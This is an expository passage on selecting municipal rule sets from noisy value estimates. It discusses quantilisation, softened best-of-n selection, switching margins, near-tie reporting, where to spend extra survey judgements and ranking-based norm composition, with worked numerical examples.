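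The guarantee covers hidden costs, but not every kind of error. Carey proves that if there is a limit to how bad hidden effects can be but not to how good, either copying the trusted options or optimising fully has a better guarantee than quantilising. In tests on three simulated control tasks and games, the optimisers scored highly on the stated reward but badly on the true one, and the quantilisers beat them each time. But only one quantiliser clearly beat imitation of human players, in a task where a one-legged robot had to hop. In a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation.

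*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to drawing an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also raises the problem of where to get the trusted distribution. Random rule sets from the candidate list would be a poor choice, because in Gupta and colleagues' example the top 1% of random sets would be worth about −26 on average, far worse than enacting nothing.

Random choice also gives up much of the available value when the scores are accurate. Suppose that 50 free-standing rules are worth 1 each, another 50 are worth −1 each, and the city knows these values exactly. The best set is worth 50, but the top 1% of random sets average only about 13, and even the top one in a million average about half the value of the best set. A council might also struggle to explain why it chose a law by lot when it knew of a better one.

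Softer selection avoids a sharp cut-off. Khalaf and colleagues study a version of best-of-*n* that picks each response with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so raising λ moves the choice from nearly random towards the top scorer. They tune λ to maximise true reward, which requires true rewards for a sample of responses. A city would need similar data, such as a large reference survey on some of its rules.

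### Margins and near ties

A simpler safeguard is to replace the existing rules only if the new set's estimated value is higher by some margin. For example, the true values of the two litter duties differ by 0.3, and the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 0.45. Without a margin, the city picks the worse duty 25% of the time, so its average regret is 0.075.

With a margin of 0.4, if the better duty is already in force, the city wrongly replaces it only 6% of the time, and the average regret falls to 0.018. If the worse duty is in force, the city wrongly keeps it 59% of the time, and the average regret rises to 0.177. The margin lowers expected regret only if the city is at least 64% sure that the existing duty is the better one.

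A fixed margin does the most harm when the estimates are precise. With a survey as precise as the Czech one, the city would almost always estimate the better duty's lead at about 0.3, so a margin of 0.4 would stop it from switching. A margin of two standard errors of the difference would solve this, because it would be only about 0.11. With the original nine-person panel, however, that margin would be 0.89, and the city would adopt the better duty only 9% of the time.

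Another option is to show the council every rule set that nearly ties with the winner. A solver can find them by excluding the best set, running again, and repeating until the total drops too far. But the list can be very long. If ten free-standing rules have scores within 0.05 of zero, all 1,024 combinations of them have totals within 0.5 of the best.

It is more practical to force each rule in or out in turn and record how much the best total falls. A hundred rules need only a hundred extra runs. The council then sees which rules are secure and which it could swap without lowering the estimated total much. When two sets are compared, errors in the rules they share cancel, so only the noise in the difference between their totals matters. If the sets differ by one swapped rule, that noise is about 1.4σ, however many rules they share. Reporting near ties does little harm when the estimates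 are good, but every set on the list was selected for its high estimated total, so that total is probably inflated.

### Asking where an answer could change the choice

More judgements reduce both disappointment and regret, but some judgements help far more than others. Suppose nine people have judged all three original litter rules, which takes twelve judgements per person, and the city must enact one of the duties or the permission to kick. It can collect 72 more judgements. The permission is so far behind that it almost never wins, so the choice is effectively between the two duties.

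| Where the 72 extra answers go | Chance of choosing the wrong duty |
|---|---|
| No extra answers | 25% |
| Kicking litter aside | 25% |
| Timeliness of the two duties | 24% |
| All twelve judgements equally | 19% |
| The eight judgements on the duties equally | 17% |
| The duties, with 15 for each civility judgement and 3 for each timeliness judgement | 16% |

Civility should get more answers because its weight is twice as high. It would take 132 answers spread over all twelve judgements to do as well as the best allocation of 72.

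For a free-standing rule, a short formula shows what another survey is worth. Let *m* be the rule's shrunken score and ω the typical amount by which the new answers would move it. The expected gain in true value is

ω × φ(*m*/ω) − |*m*| × Φ(−|*m*|/ω),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the share of the curve below a given point. If ω is 0.1, the gain is 0.040 for a rule at zero, 0.008 for a rule at 0.1, and almost nothing for a rule at 0.3. When the estimates are already good, ω is small and further questions are mostly a waste of money.

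The ranking of the values may need to be checked before any of the judgements are. If timeliness really ranks above civility, the permission to kick wins with a score of 1, and no number of extra answers about the duties would reveal the mistake in the ranking.

### Choosing from rankings alone

Some of these errors arise because the method requires numbers that people don't have. In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) ask the policy maker only to rank the values and mark which values each rule promotes. Rules that promote higher values rank higher. Their method compares two rule sets by counting the top-ranked rules in each, and uses lower ranks only to break ties.

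The example is an airport border with seven candidate rules. One lets everybody cross freely and promotes free movement. The other six promote safety by requiring things like identity documents, a security check or a customs form. The free-crossing rule conflicts with all six.

When the policy maker ranks free movement first, the older scoring method gives the free crossing 2 points and each safety rule 1, so three compatible safety rules still beat it by 3 to 2. The new method gives the free crossing a weight of 7, one more than the combined weight of all six safety rules, so the free crossing wins. A solver still works with numbers, but they follow from the ranking, so nobody has to invent them.

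In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar argue that labels are also easier to provide than degrees of promotion. That is an advantage, but the choice of rules now depends entirely on the ranking. If safety ranks first, the method replaces the open border with an identity or passport check, a security check and a customs form. Suppose 52% of residents put safety first and the city surveys 400 of them. In about 21% of such surveys, a majority would put free movement first, and the city would open the border by mistake.

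Leaving out degrees also loses information when people can supply it. Both litter duties promote civility and neither promotes timeliness, so the 2020 method ranks them equally. Breaking the tie at random gives an average regret of 0.15, twice the regret from using nine people's noisy scores. More detailed labels could separate the duties, but people would sometimes choose the wrong label too.

Selection also favours mistaken labels, just as it favours inflated scores. Suppose that 10 of 100 rules promote the top value and the other 90 don't, and that the panel labels 90% of each group correctly. It will mark nine of the ten, along with nine of the other 90. The marked rules will win any conflict with unmarked ones, although half of them don't promote the top value. The method doesn't estimate a total, so the council can't be disappointed by one, but residents still have to live under the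 wrong rules.
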